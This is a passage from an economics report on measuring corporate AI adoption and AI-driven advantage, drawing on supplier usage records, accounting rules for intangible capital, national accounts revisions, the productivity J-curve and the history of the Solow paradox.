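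The study then compared each company with itself over time, adjusting for changes common to all companies in a given year. Outside technology, companies' net profit margins were about 2.7 percentage points lower at a score of 3 than at a score of 1, and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. The researchers interpret this as a J-curve in profits. But the dip shrinks and loses statistical significance once they allow for separate trends in each sector, and the estimate of the large gain is based on only 19 companies. Technology companies showed no clear dip, and their margins were about 5 points higher at a score of 5. The researchers say that none of this establishes cause.

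Revenue per employee shows no such rise. Outside technology, companies with scores of 2 and 3 had about 4% lower revenue per employee than those with a score of 1, while companies with a score of 5 had practically the same as those with a score of 1. The estimate for a score of 5 has a standard error of 3.8%, so a true gain of 5% would be well within the margin of error. The result rules out a very large average gain among these companies, but not a gain of the size an economist would realistically look for.

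### Records held by suppliers

Suppliers' telemetry avoids most of these problems because it records use as it happens. The most detailed study so far is by Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI and the rest were its paid contractors. They counted weekly messages, active users and output tokens at organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. For 1,764 of these organisations, they could also link use to job titles.

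To compare customers with other companies, the researchers matched accounts to listed US companies, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and added each company's financial data. They ended up with usage records for 417 listed customers and a comparison group of 11,784 other listed companies. The customers were much larger, with median 2024 revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $210 million for the rest, and about seven times as many employees. Within an industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others to adopt in a given year. The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers kept all of the other companies but only a random sample of the matched customers, to protect commercially sensitive information.

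Companies with more intangible capital per employee were also more likely to adopt. Chatterji and colleagues found this for each of the three kinds they estimated, which were accumulated spending up to 2021 on research, on software, and on selling and administration (a rough proxy for the quality of a company's organisation). The data predate ChatGPT, so AI use cannot have caused the earlier investment. When the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy industries, only the link with research spending remained statistically significant.

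Among companies that have adopted, however, use per employee falls with size. By the study's estimates, a customer with twice as many employees as an otherwise similar one generated about 37% fewer output tokens per employee, though its total use would still be about 26% higher. Messages per active user hardly varied with size, so large companies seem to have a smaller share of staff using the product rather than less active users. A survey that finds the highest adoption rates among large firms could therefore mislead readers about where AI intensity is highest.

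Chatterji and colleagues also found that the half of customers that used the product most per employee tended to have higher revenue per employee than the other half. With controls for size, assets and industry, the relationship between use and revenue per employee was no longer statistically significant. Because the sample was small, this result, like the one from company filings, is weak evidence either way.

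The records also contradict surveys, which often find more AI use among leaders. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after adoption, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives did, so an executive's own use is a poor guide to the firm's.

The main weakness of a supplier's records is that they omit other suppliers' products, personal accounts, and applications that firms built themselves. A customer that moved all its work from OpenAI to Anthropic would appear in OpenAI's records to have given up AI. A firm that divided heavy use equally among four suppliers could look typical in each one's records.

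The ChatGPT Enterprise data also exclude use through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software call a model without anyone typing. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a large part of the API traffic that customers sent directly to Anthropic, and found that in 77% of this use customers handed tasks over to the model instead of working through them with it, compared with about half in Anthropic's chat product. A bank whose software uses a model to read a million documents every night could be one of the heaviest AI users in its industry and have no chat accounts. Combining several suppliers' records would help, but Anthropic published its API results by type of task, not by company.

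### The gap between heavy and typical users

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* makes the best-known claim that heavy users are moving further ahead of typical ones. Each month OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with those between the 45th and 55th percentiles, which it calls typical. The ratio between the two groups rose from 2.6 in January 2026 to 8.3 in June, when it ranged from 5.3 in manufacturing to 11.7 in information and technology.

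Much of the increase probably reflects a change in the kind of use. By June, Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other long tasks, produced 64% of the output tokens in Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent that edits files for an hour generates far more text than a chatbot that answers a question. A firm that gives such an agent to its programmers will move up the ranking quickly, and it may benefit greatly from the agent. But an agent that fails and retries five times also uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once.

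Using active users as the denominator also affects the ranking. Suppose two firms each have 10,000 employees. The first has 100 active users who generate a million tokens each, and the second has 8,000 who generate 200,000 each. The first firm generates five times as many tokens per active user, but the second generates 16 times as many per employee. OpenAI's ranking would put the first firm ahead, although only 1% of its staff use AI.

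The figures also do not form a long series. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, compared tokens per worker at 95th-percentile and typical firms. It reported a gap of 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025. Those numbers are not comparable with the 2.6 and the 8.3 because the definitions differ.

OpenAI sells the product whose use it is measuring, and customers who believe they are falling behind have a reason to buy more of it. The company offers them a personalised benchmark, and its reports advise them on how to close the gap. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026). These incentives don't make the figures wrong, and OpenAI publishes its definitions, but outsiders cannot recompute the results. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who also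 led the study of ChatGPT Enterprise, told Capelouto that measuring the return on AI is "frankly difficult to do". He also said that in earlier upheavals, such as the arrival of the internet, other firms caught up once the gains were proven.

### A flat adoption rate with a growing gap

The Census Bureau's AI adoption rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, while the gap in OpenAI's data tripled. The two sources cover different populations, since OpenAI's customers are worldwide and all use AI by definition, but they don't contradict each other. A hypothetical industry shows how both can happen at once.

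Suppose the industry has 100 firms, and the same 20 use AI in January and in June. Each of the 20 has ten active users. Two of these firms are heavy users, and the other 18 are ordinary.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Tokens per active user, ordinary users | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Tokens per active user, heavy users | 260,000 | 1,245,000 |
| Heavy users compared with ordinary users | 2.6 times | 8.3 times |
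| Share of the industry's tokens from the two heavy users | 22% | 48% |

The adoption rate is 20% in both months, although total use more than doubled and two firms now account for almost half of it. Adoption rates also miss growth in real use. Among organisations that already had ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, Chatterji and colleagues found that output tokens grew roughly fourfold by March 2026.

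A rising adoption rate could mislead in the same way. If 20 more firms in the example bought a few licences in June, the rate would double to 40% and AI would appear to be spreading, but the two heavy users would be as far ahead of the original 18 as before.

The example assumes that the two heavy users are the same firms in both months, but OpenAI's figures do not support this. OpenAI redraws the top tenth every month, so a firm could be in it in January because of one large software project and be back among the typical customers by June, replaced by a firm with a project of its own. The gap could then widen from month to month without any single firm building a lead. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many of January's top tenth were still there in June.

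## Intangible capital missing from the accounts

A firm that stays ahead through AI has usually built up intangible capital as well as spending heavily on tokens. Most of that capital is missing from the firm's balance sheet, so outsiders can't use the balance sheet to see how much of it the firm has.

When accountants capitalise spending, they record it as an asset on the balance sheet and deduct it from profit gradually as the asset loses value. Otherwise, they deduct the full amount from that year's profit and record no asset. If a firm spends $1 million on a machine and $1 million teaching its staff to work with AI, only the machine appears on its balance sheet.

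### What company accounts keep

In September 2025, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for US companies, revised its rules for software that a company builds for its own use. Under the older rules, according to the accounting firm Deloitte, a company starts capitalising costs once it has finished the preliminary stage of a project. The revision drops project stages because software development often doesn't follow them neatly. According to RSM (2025), another accounting firm, a company will instead start once management has committed the money, the company will probably finish the software and use it as intended, and no significant development uncertainty remains.

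The uncertainty test matters most for AI. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* notes that where uncertainty comes from novel or unproven features, a company may be able to remove it only by coding and testing. The company must also settle its performance requirements, which EY's *FASB modernizes guidance on accounting for internal-use software* (2025) describes as what it needs the software to do. Suppose a bank spends $400,000 a month for a year on an AI agent that reviews loan files. Its developers need nine months to get test results they trust and agree on which decisions the agent may make. The bank must expense the first $3.6 million and can capitalise at most $1.2 million. A rival that spends the same amount on a routine booking system could capitalise nearly all of it.

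The new rule takes effect in fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2027, according to Schneider Downs. FASB expects little change for most software, but it expects companies to capitalise less of the cost of software that customers access through the cloud. If cloud companies' recorded software shrinks in 2028, the rule may be the reason. KPMG reports that FASB considered requiring a yearly table of each company's capitalised software costs, with the opening balance, additions and reductions, but left it out. That table would have shown outsiders how much each company adds in a year, which they cannot work out from the closing balance.

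US companies also expense staff training, the conversion of old data, work redesign and most research. The international standard IAS 38, which companies in the European Union and many other countries follow, requires a company to capitalise development work if it can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible, will probably bring in benefits and has costs it can measure reliably. Training and reorganisation are still expensed under IAS 38. A European firm may therefore record as an asset the same development work that an American competitor has already expensed, and the difference between their balance sheets would then partly reflect accounting rules.

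Under both sets of rules, bought technology is also recorded more fully than technology built in-house. A firm that pays $50 million for a start-up with a working AI tool has to estimate the tool's value and record it. A rival whose own staff built an equivalent tool may record almost nothing. Recorded intangible assets therefore show fairly well what a company has bought, but they are a poor measure of what it can do. A regulator would learn more by asking each firm for its total AI spending, including wages and training, however it was accounted for.

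### AI rented by the month or the token

Many firms own no AI system and pay a supplier by the month or by the token. National accounts, the official statistics on a country's output, income and investment, treat most of this spending as a purchased input, like electricity. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, in a late draft of the new international guidance on digitalisation, treats a software licence of more than a year as the user's asset and a shorter one as a purchased service. For practical reasons, it also counts a one-year licence that renews automatically as an asset. Two firms could therefore use the same product every day, one on a monthly plan and the other on an annual plan that renews automatically, and only the second would appear to have invested in it.

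The difference also affects labour productivity. Two firms could each have 100 workers, $30 million in sales and $10 million in other purchases, and use the same AI with the same results. One rents the AI for $2 million a year, while the other paid $6 million up front for a three-year licence.

| | Renter | Licence holder |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $30m | $30m |
| Purchased inputs, including rented AI | $12m | $10m |
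| Value added | $18m | $20m |
| Value added per worker | $180,000 | $200,000 |

The licence holder looks 11% more productive, although both firms pay $6 million over three years. Measuring TFP with the licence counted as capital would remove most of the difference, but ranking firms by value added per worker would not. The international study of leading firms by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal ranked companies this way, as do many other studies, because company accounts rarely offer better data.

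Renting also splits the intangible capital between the developer, which owns the model, and the customer, which owns the prompts, connections and habits that make it useful. The customer's accounts include neither. The United Nations chapter notes that the shift from owning software to renting it makes TFP growth harder to analyze, and suggests that statisticians may need more detailed categories for cloud services. A separate line for AI fees in business surveys would help more than most refinements of the asset rules, because it would make renters and owners comparable.

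### What national accounts are starting to count

Statisticians compile national accounts using a common manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Economic and Social Council adopted a new edition as the international standard in June 2025 through its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The previous edition, from 2008, already counted software and research as investment, though company accountants treat most research as an expense. The new edition also counts data that a firm collects and organises for its own use, provided the firm uses them in production for more than a year. It classes AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them separately.

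| AI-related spending | US company accounts | 2025 SNA |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Asset | Asset |
| Software built for own use | Asset once the conditions hold | Asset |
| Research | Mostly current cost | Asset |
| Collecting and organising data | Mostly current cost | Asset if useful for over a year |
| Training staff, redesigning work | Current cost | Current cost |
| Tokens, monthly subscriptions | Current cost | Purchased input |

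Even the new edition values data that a firm produces for itself at the cost of production. KPMG's archive of past software migrations would enter at the cost of recording and organising it, however hard it is for a new entrant to copy. An AI system that learns from use also gains value without any recorded investment, because the United Nations expects the cost of that learning to be small. Statisticians may instead assume a longer life for the system. If a firm's AI improves because thousands of staff correct it every day, the gain would then show up as total factor productivity.

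Few official figures reflect this yet. The United Nations set a target of 2029 to 2030 for all countries to apply the new edition of the manual, but minutes of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which oversees it, describe those dates as "only guidelines". Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is revising the European rules to match, according to EU Reporter. Canada has worked on estimates of data assets since 2019, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025).

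The US accounts still follow the 2008 edition, but BEA has produced a trial version of the change. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) sets out the method. BEA cannot observe investment in data directly, so it estimates the share of each occupation's time spent producing data: 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators, and 10% for software developers. It multiplies these shares by wages, then scales up for other costs such as equipment. If an industry paid its database administrators $10 million, $6 million would count, and a scaling factor of 2 would bring the investment to $12 million.

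By this method, US data investment was $875 billion in 2024, and the stock of data was worth almost $2 trillion. Private investment in data is of the same order as private investment in software or in research. The method is seriously limited for finding leaders, though, because it applies one share to everyone in an occupation. A bank that has spent three years preparing its records for AI would have the same estimated data investment as a bank with similar staff that has done nothing. Even monthly figures from BEA would not distinguish the two.

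Productivity statistics have the same gap. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that US TFP outside farming rose 0.8% in 2025. The only intangible assets that BLS counts as capital are software, research and artistic originals such as films. This intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital input in 2024. If firms spent more on training and reorganising in 2025 because of AI, the 0.8% includes both the good and bad effects of that spending. OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to cover more by including corporate training in its estimates of AI investment in EU countries. It applies coefficients from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics to existing national figures, so it too describes countries rather than firms.

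### A wider definition of investment

Most researchers measure the missing capital using a framework that the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel set out in a series of papers in the 2000s. Under this framework, spending is investment if a firm gives up output today to have more later, however its accounts classify the spending. The framework divides intangible investment into computerised information (software and databases), innovative property (research, designs and other new products) and economic competencies (brands, staff training and the way a firm organises its work).

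AI spending falls into all three categories. National accounts already cover computerised information reasonably well and much of innovative property, but they leave out economic competencies almost entirely, including a firm's work on redesigning jobs around AI. *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2009) estimated that US statistics for 2003 omitted as much as $800 billion of investment. When this investment was counted, output per worker grew faster than in the official figures, and growth in capital explained most of the increase, which left less for TFP. How much of a lead is attributed to efficiency therefore depends on which assets statisticians count as capital.

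Organisational investment is the hardest item to estimate. Firms keep no record of it, so Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed that managers spend a fifth of their time building the organisation and valued that time at their salaries. This may be adequate for an average across decades, but it is little help in detecting AI-driven change, because a firm whose managers suddenly devote half their time to redesigning work would still be assigned a fifth.

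### From yearly spending to a stock

Spending from several years adds up to a stock, but old work loses value. Cleaned data go out of date, and trained people leave. Economists therefore use the perpetual inventory method:

S(t) = (1 − d) × S(t−1) + U(t)

S is the stock at the end of a year, U is that year's spending and d is the share of the stock that wears out each year. If d is 20%, a firm that starts with no stock and spends $10 million a year has a stock of $10 million after one year, $18 million after two and $24.4 million after three.

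| Type of spending | Depreciation per year | Stock after 5 years of $10m | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, a common default | 15% | $37.1m | $66.7m |
| Organisational spending, common rate with company accounts | 20% | $33.6m | $50m |
| Software, and data in BEA's estimates | 33% | $26.0m | $30m |
| Organisational spending, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel | 40% | $23.1m | $25m |

Researchers often estimate the intangible capital of listed companies by assuming that 30% of selling and administrative expenses are investment and depreciating that investment at 20% a year. Ryan Peters and Lucian Taylor made this version popular. Chatterji and colleagues used this kind of estimate when they found that companies rich in intangibles adopted ChatGPT Enterprise earlier. The 30% applies equally to sales commissions and AI training, so a firm that shifts spending from commissions to training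 leaves its estimated stock unchanged.

The choice of depreciation rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose one firm spent $40 million reorganising itself five years ago and nothing since, while its rival has just spent $10 million. At 20% depreciation a year, the first firm's investment is still worth $13.1 million, which puts it ahead. At 40% it is worth $3.1 million, and the rival is ahead. There is no settled rate for work processes built around AI. A workflow designed around the weaknesses of one model may be useless a year later, while a well-organised archive could outlast several generations of models. A ranking that does not hold at both 20% and 40% should probably be disregarded.

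The starting value of the stock also needs care. BEA had no estimates for years before 1997, so it divided that year's investment by the depreciation rate, as if firms had always spent at that level. With a depreciation rate of one third, only 13% of the starting value remains after five years, and Santiago Calderón leaves the first five years out of the results. The same method would badly mismeasure AI capital. A firm that spent its first $10 million on AI in 2024 would start with a stock of $30 million, most of it from years when the firm spent nothing on AI.

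### How the J-curve arises

Leaving out intangible investment makes measured productivity too low at some times and too high at others. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) adds this investment to the standard calculation of productivity growth, and the working-paper version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the steps in detail. In simplified form, a firm produces goods for sale, worth Y, and intangible capital for its own use, worth U. It does so with labour, recorded capital and S, the unrecorded stock of intangible capital it built up earlier.

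Each dollar of S has to earn a yearly return, r, that covers interest and depreciation. If the firm's true efficiency and its recorded inputs stay the same, total output Y + U can grow only because the hidden stock has grown, so

change in Y + change in U = r × change in S

and therefore

change in Y = r × change in S − change in U

The statistician observes Y, labour and recorded capital. Recorded inputs have not changed, so any change in Y goes down as TFP growth. The error in recorded TFP growth, as a share of output, is

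(r × change in S − change in U) / Y

Recorded TFP growth is too low when unrecorded investment rises by more than the yearly return on the hidden stock does, and too high when the return rises by more or when investment falls. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' growth-rate version, recorded TFP growth is too low when unrecorded investment grows faster than the capital stock and too high when it grows more slowly. The two errors cancel if investment and the stock grow at the same pace.

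Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, ignoring machines and materials. In years 1 to 3, 10 of them redesign work around AI instead of producing, and in year 4 they return to production. Their redesign work is worth what it costs, $1 million a year. The hidden stock it builds wears out at 20% a year and the interest rate is 10%, so r, the sum of the two, is 30%.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Hidden stock at start | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker |
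|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $10.00m | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | $9.00m | $90,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $1.00m | $9.30m | $93,000 |
| 3 | 10 | $1.80m | $9.54m | $95,400 |
| 4 | 0 | $2.44m | $10.73m | $107,300 |
| 5 | 0 | $1.95m | $10.59m | $105,900 |
| 6 | 0 | $1.56m | $10.47m | $104,700 |

The firm's true TFP is the same in every row. In year 1, total output is still $10 million, but $1 million of it is unrecorded redesign work. In year 4, the firm has 100 workers in production and $2.44 million of hidden capital, which at 30% adds $0.73 million. An observer would see a 10% drop followed by a recovery to 7% above the starting point, and might well attribute the recovery to new management.

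Recorded output per worker starts growing long before it returns to its original level. Between years 1 and 2 it rises 3.3%, although the firm is no more efficient, and it is still 7% below where it began. The firm would appear to be improving in a ranking by growth but lagging in a ranking by level. In year 1, neither ranking could show whether the redesign was any good, because output per worker would have dropped to $90,000 even if the work had been worthless. Only from year 2 would the figures differ, staying at $90,000 after a worthless redesign but rising to $93,000 after this one. A survey could, however, ask from the first month how many staff are working on redesign.

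Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures once they counted the intangibles that go with computers and software. The working paper's abstract gives a figure of 11.3% for the end of 2004, which implies that official TFP growth was too low by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. They found the effects of AI at the time to be "small but growing". The correction for research was negligible despite large research spending. That spending had grown steadily for decades, so the error from leaving intangible investment out of output offset the error from leaving intangible capital out of inputs.

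Data look similar to research on this measure. In BEA's trial figures, real investment in data grew by about 4.5% a year and the real stock by about 4.6%, over slightly different periods, so leaving data out has probably done little to distort TFP growth so far. Counting data as investment raises average GDP growth by only 0.07 percentage points a year. A sudden jump in data work for AI would increase the distortion, at first by making productivity growth look weaker than it is.

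### Equally efficient firms that look different

The J-curve describes one firm over time, but the same omission can also make equally efficient firms look different at a single date. With the numbers above, a firm that never redesigned anything produces $100,000 per worker. A second firm, which moved 10 workers to redesign this year, records $90,000. A third has kept 10 workers on redesign for decades. Its hidden stock has settled at $5 million, with $1 million of new work each year replacing what wears out. That stock earns $1.5 million a year, so the firm records output of $10.5 million, or $105,000 per worker.

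The oldest redesigner therefore appears 17% more productive than the newest, although both do the same thing. Its recorded productivity growth is accurate because nothing is changing, but its recorded productivity level stays too high as long as it keeps the team. The excess is the interest on the hidden stock, $0.5 million a year. In ordinary TFP figures, this interest looks the same as the effect of skilful management. Some of it may reflect skilful management, if good managers started the team, but the accounts cannot show whether it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that their method might show whether intangibles account for the wide gap between leading and median firms.

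Counting the hidden capital properly can obscure AI-driven advantage. With the $5 million on the books, the third firm's TFP lead vanishes, because its extra capital explains its extra output. Anyone who tracked only TFP would conclude that the advantage had gone. But if the redesign was all about AI, the firm's five-point lead over the first firm is still AI-driven, since it would disappear without the AI. Monitoring that advantage therefore also requires tracking the estimated stock of hidden capital.

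A lead of this kind is also not necessarily worrying. The third firm earns an ordinary return, about what it would get by investing $5 million elsewhere at 10%, and a rival that put 10 people on the same task could catch up in some years. A hidden asset would be worrying if it earned far more than it cost, year after year, and rivals failed to build their own. Cost-based estimates cannot identify such an asset, because they value every asset at what the firm spent on it.

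### Estimates from share prices

Investors, however, care about what an asset will earn. If a company's recorded assets are worth $100 million and investors will pay $160 million for the company, they presumably expect something from assets that the accounts leave out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues turn this into an estimate with a regression on US listed companies from 1961 to 2017:

market value = a + b × total assets + c × research stock

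The study calculates research stock using the perpetual inventory method. The coefficient on recorded assets, b, was close to 1, as expected if a dollar of recorded assets is worth a dollar. Among companies in the same industry and year, the coefficient on research stock, c, was 3.0, so each dollar of research stock went with about three dollars of market value. The study attributes the other two dollars to unrecorded investment that goes along with research and to the cost of expanding quickly.

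The estimate of c depends a good deal on what else is in the equation. Comparing each company with itself over time lowered c to 2.4. Adding a stock built from selling and administrative expenses lowered c to 2.2 in the comparison within industries, and a dollar of the added stock was worth about $1.40. Some of the hidden capital that had been attributed to research was therefore organisational spending. There were no comparable company data for computers, so the computer multiplier comes from earlier research by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, which put the market value of a dollar of computer capital at almost $12. Its standard error was about $4, so the plausible range runs from roughly $4 to $20. The size of the software J-curve depends heavily on this multiplier, and at a multiplier of 1 there is no hidden capital and no curve.

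The method also assumes that share prices are right. In the $160 million company, hidden capital is $60 million. If the market falls 25% in a few weeks, the company is worth $120 million and its estimated hidden capital drops by two thirds, to $20 million, even though its staff's training and its databases haven't changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the research multiplier separately for each year and found that it varied substantially, in line with overall share valuations.

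Comparing companies in the same industry on the same date removes valuation swings that affect them all equally, but not investors' enthusiasm for particular companies, which in a boom may be greatest for those that talk most about AI. Averaging over several years would help, but the signal would be slower. A high valuation can also reflect expected profits from market power, which the equation would count as intangible capital. This matters less for detecting capability concentration than for measuring productivity, since a company with AI that nobody else can get should be worth more than it cost to build. The method still requires companies to be listed, or at least to have a credible price.

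*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* offers a first look at whether investors see AI as intangible capital. It uses Tobin's q, measured there as the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. The median was 1.4 and the highest value was 48, and training and reorganisation seem unlikely to make up most of a ratio that high. A quarter of the observations were below 0.73, which taken literally would mean negative hidden capital. The study found that a higher q went with deeper AI adoption among technology companies, but found no such link among other companies.

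Outside the technology sector, AI may not have built much that investors value, or investors may be unable to see what it has built. Share prices cannot show which explanation is right, because investors rely heavily on company accounts, and those accounts leave out spending on intangible capital.

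## The delay between IT investment and measured productivity

The US economy as a whole seems to have gone through something like a single firm's J-curve with computers, but over a much longer time. American businesses had been buying computers since the 1950s. Yet growth in output per hour outside farming slowed from about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 to about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the faster rate and in 47 years at the slower one. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have since called this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

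People now cite the productivity paradox to explain why AI has had so little visible effect on productivity statistics. How much the paradox explains depends on why computers took so long to raise measured productivity. Part of the delay occurred because firms had not yet gained anything from computers, and part because statisticians did not record gains that firms already had.

### From electric motors to the boom of the late 1990s

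In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft down to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, most put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel but gained little else. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then place machines in the order materials moved through the factory, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

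Electrifying factories took decades, partly because the old buildings still worked and few owners wanted to scrap them. David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. In the 1920s, annual TFP growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher than in the previous decade, and the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the increase. The San Francisco Fed (2026) sets this history beside AI on a timeline, with commercial electric lighting in 1879 and the motor on each machine in the 1920s.

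Firm-level evidence suggests that computers worked in the same way. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared productivity growth with growth in computer stock at 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as any ordinary investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were slowly making other changes that made the computers more productive, such as new procedures and new divisions of responsibility. Some of the increase could be statistical, because errors in computer data obscure a small one-year change more easily than a large seven-year one. But the result fits David's account and has proved hard to explain without slow complementary investment.

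In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve Board pointed out a simpler reason why computers did not show up in measured growth in the 1980s, which was that there were too few of them. In standard growth accounting, an asset adds to output growth by its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers earn 1% of income and the stock grows by 25% a year, they add a quarter of a percentage point, which is hard to see. If they later earn 2% and the stock grows by 40%, they add 0.8 points. These are round numbers, but the change in the 1990s was of this kind.

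In the second half of the 1990s, annual productivity growth rose by about one percentage point. Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2000 that using information technology (IT) and producing computers together explained about two thirds of the rise. Kevin Stiroh found in industry-level data that practically all of it came from industries that either made IT or used it most intensively.

The resolution was incomplete. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that computers did not measure up to the great inventions of the past, and the boom faded around 2004. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that, outside the industries that make computers, manufacturers that used a lot of IT had shown no clear productivity lead since the late 1990s. Where output per worker had risen, it was because employment had fallen even faster than output. So there has been one boom in the computer era, which lasted under ten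 years and began 14 years after the IBM PC and 45 years after the first commercial computers.

Walmart may be the most useful case from these years for detecting AI-driven advantage. According to McKinsey, it had only 9% of its market in 1987 but sold about 40% more per employee than its competitors. By the mid-1990s its share was 27% and its lead was 48%. If competitors' sales per employee are set at 100 in both years, Walmart's lead raised the industry average to about 103 in 1987 and about 110 in the mid-1990s. Most of that increase came from Walmart's growing market share rather than its widening lead. Its advantage was therefore already large in 1987, the year of Solow's remark, but had little effect on the industry average until its share grew. IT was only one source of the advantage, along with better logistics and larger stores.

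### Four sources of delay

Of the four sources of delay, only reorganisation postpones the gain itself. A firm that has bought the technology but not yet changed how it works has gained little from it, so even perfect measurement would show little gain. The other three sources affect only how the gain is recorded.

Price indices that miss quality improvements can hide productivity gains from IT. Suppose a computer maker sells the same number of computers at $2,000 each two years in a row, but the second year's computers are twice as fast. An index that compares only the prices would show no change, so the maker's real output would look flat although the computing power it sold had doubled. US statisticians began adjusting computer prices for quality in the mid-1980s, but the adjustment is much harder for software and services. The error also shifts measured productivity between industries.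 A bank that buys the faster computers has more capital than the figures show, so its total factor productivity looks too high, while the computer maker's looks too low.

In services, measurement problems can hide a productivity gain from AI entirely. Suppose a law firm reviews 1,000 contracts a year, at 10 hours each and $300 an hour, for revenue of $3 million. AI then halves the time per contract, so the firm bills 5,000 hours instead of 10,000 and earns $1.5 million. If the price index for legal services follows the hourly rate, the index does not change, measured real output halves along with hours, and measured labour productivity stays at $300 an hour. Yet the firm reviews twice as many contracts per hour, and its clients pay half as much for each. The economist Zvi Griliches warned in 1994 that most computers had gone into finance, trade and other services, where output is hard to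 measure. The heaviest AI users are largely in the same industries.

National accounts record what people pay for, so their measure of output leaves out most of the value of a free search engine or chatbot. It also leaves out the intangible capital behind the J-curve.

Publication adds the last part of the delay. Quarterly labour productivity figures normally appear about five weeks after the quarter ends. The 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed that year's third-quarter figures, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*. Figures by industry take much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 came out on 20 November 2026, and the plant-level dispersion series ends years earlier.

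The first published productivity figures are often wrong. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that the official figures were missing a rise in productivity, and later revisions mostly proved him right. Some of the revision came from a change of definition in 1999, when US statisticians began counting software as investment. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in May 2026 that identifying structural change in real time is "extraordinarily difficult" (Reuters, *Fed's Williams*, 2026).

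### Could measurement errors explain a slowdown?

After 2004, productivity growth fell from about 2.8% a year to about 1.3%, just as smartphones and social media were spreading. Many people in the technology industry suspected that the statistics were missing the new products. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this idea in 2016, as did Chad Syverson in 2017, and both studies found that it did not adequately explain the slowdown.

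Byrne and his co-authors agreed that official prices for IT equipment were wrong, but found that correcting them made the productivity slowdown after 2004 look worse. The US made more of its own computers between 1995 and 2004 than it did afterwards, when it imported a growing share, so the correction added more to American output in the earlier period. They accepted that free services such as search and social media benefit people a great deal, but considered these mainly a better use of leisure time, which makes people better off without making businesses more efficient. The estimated benefit was also too small to make up for the slowdown.

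Syverson calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the productivity slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at 2.8% from 2004 to 2015, the US economy would have produced about 17% more, or some $3 trillion a year. Estimates of the value people get from free digital services fell far short of that. For the industries that make and run digital technology to account for the missing output, their true growth would have to have been several times their measured growth. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of countries, but no more in those that produced or used more digital technology, where unmeasured digital output should have made the slowdown look worse.

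These findings weaken the argument, now popular again, that the productivity statistics must be wrong. A measurement error can explain a change in growth only if the error grows. For the argument to hold today, free chatbots would have to add more unrecorded value each year than search engines and smartphones did in their day, which is possible but needs evidence.

However, these findings do not carry over to comparisons between firms. Byrne, Syverson and the others studied the growth of whole economies, in which the revenue lost by the law firm in the example is saved by its clients and may well show up in their productivity. A ranking of law firms by revenue per hour would still place that firm no higher than before.

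### Early results for AI in firms

Goldschlag's evidence of a J-curve among manufacturers comes from 2025 research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on AI in US manufacturing in 2017 and 2021. The AI was mostly industrial, such as software that spots defects in camera images, rather than chatbots. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots, cut staff, and became less productive and less profitable in the short run. The estimated loss was much larger once the researchers accounted for plants choosing whether to adopt. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of the loss among older plants was associated with their giving up structured ways of managing production.

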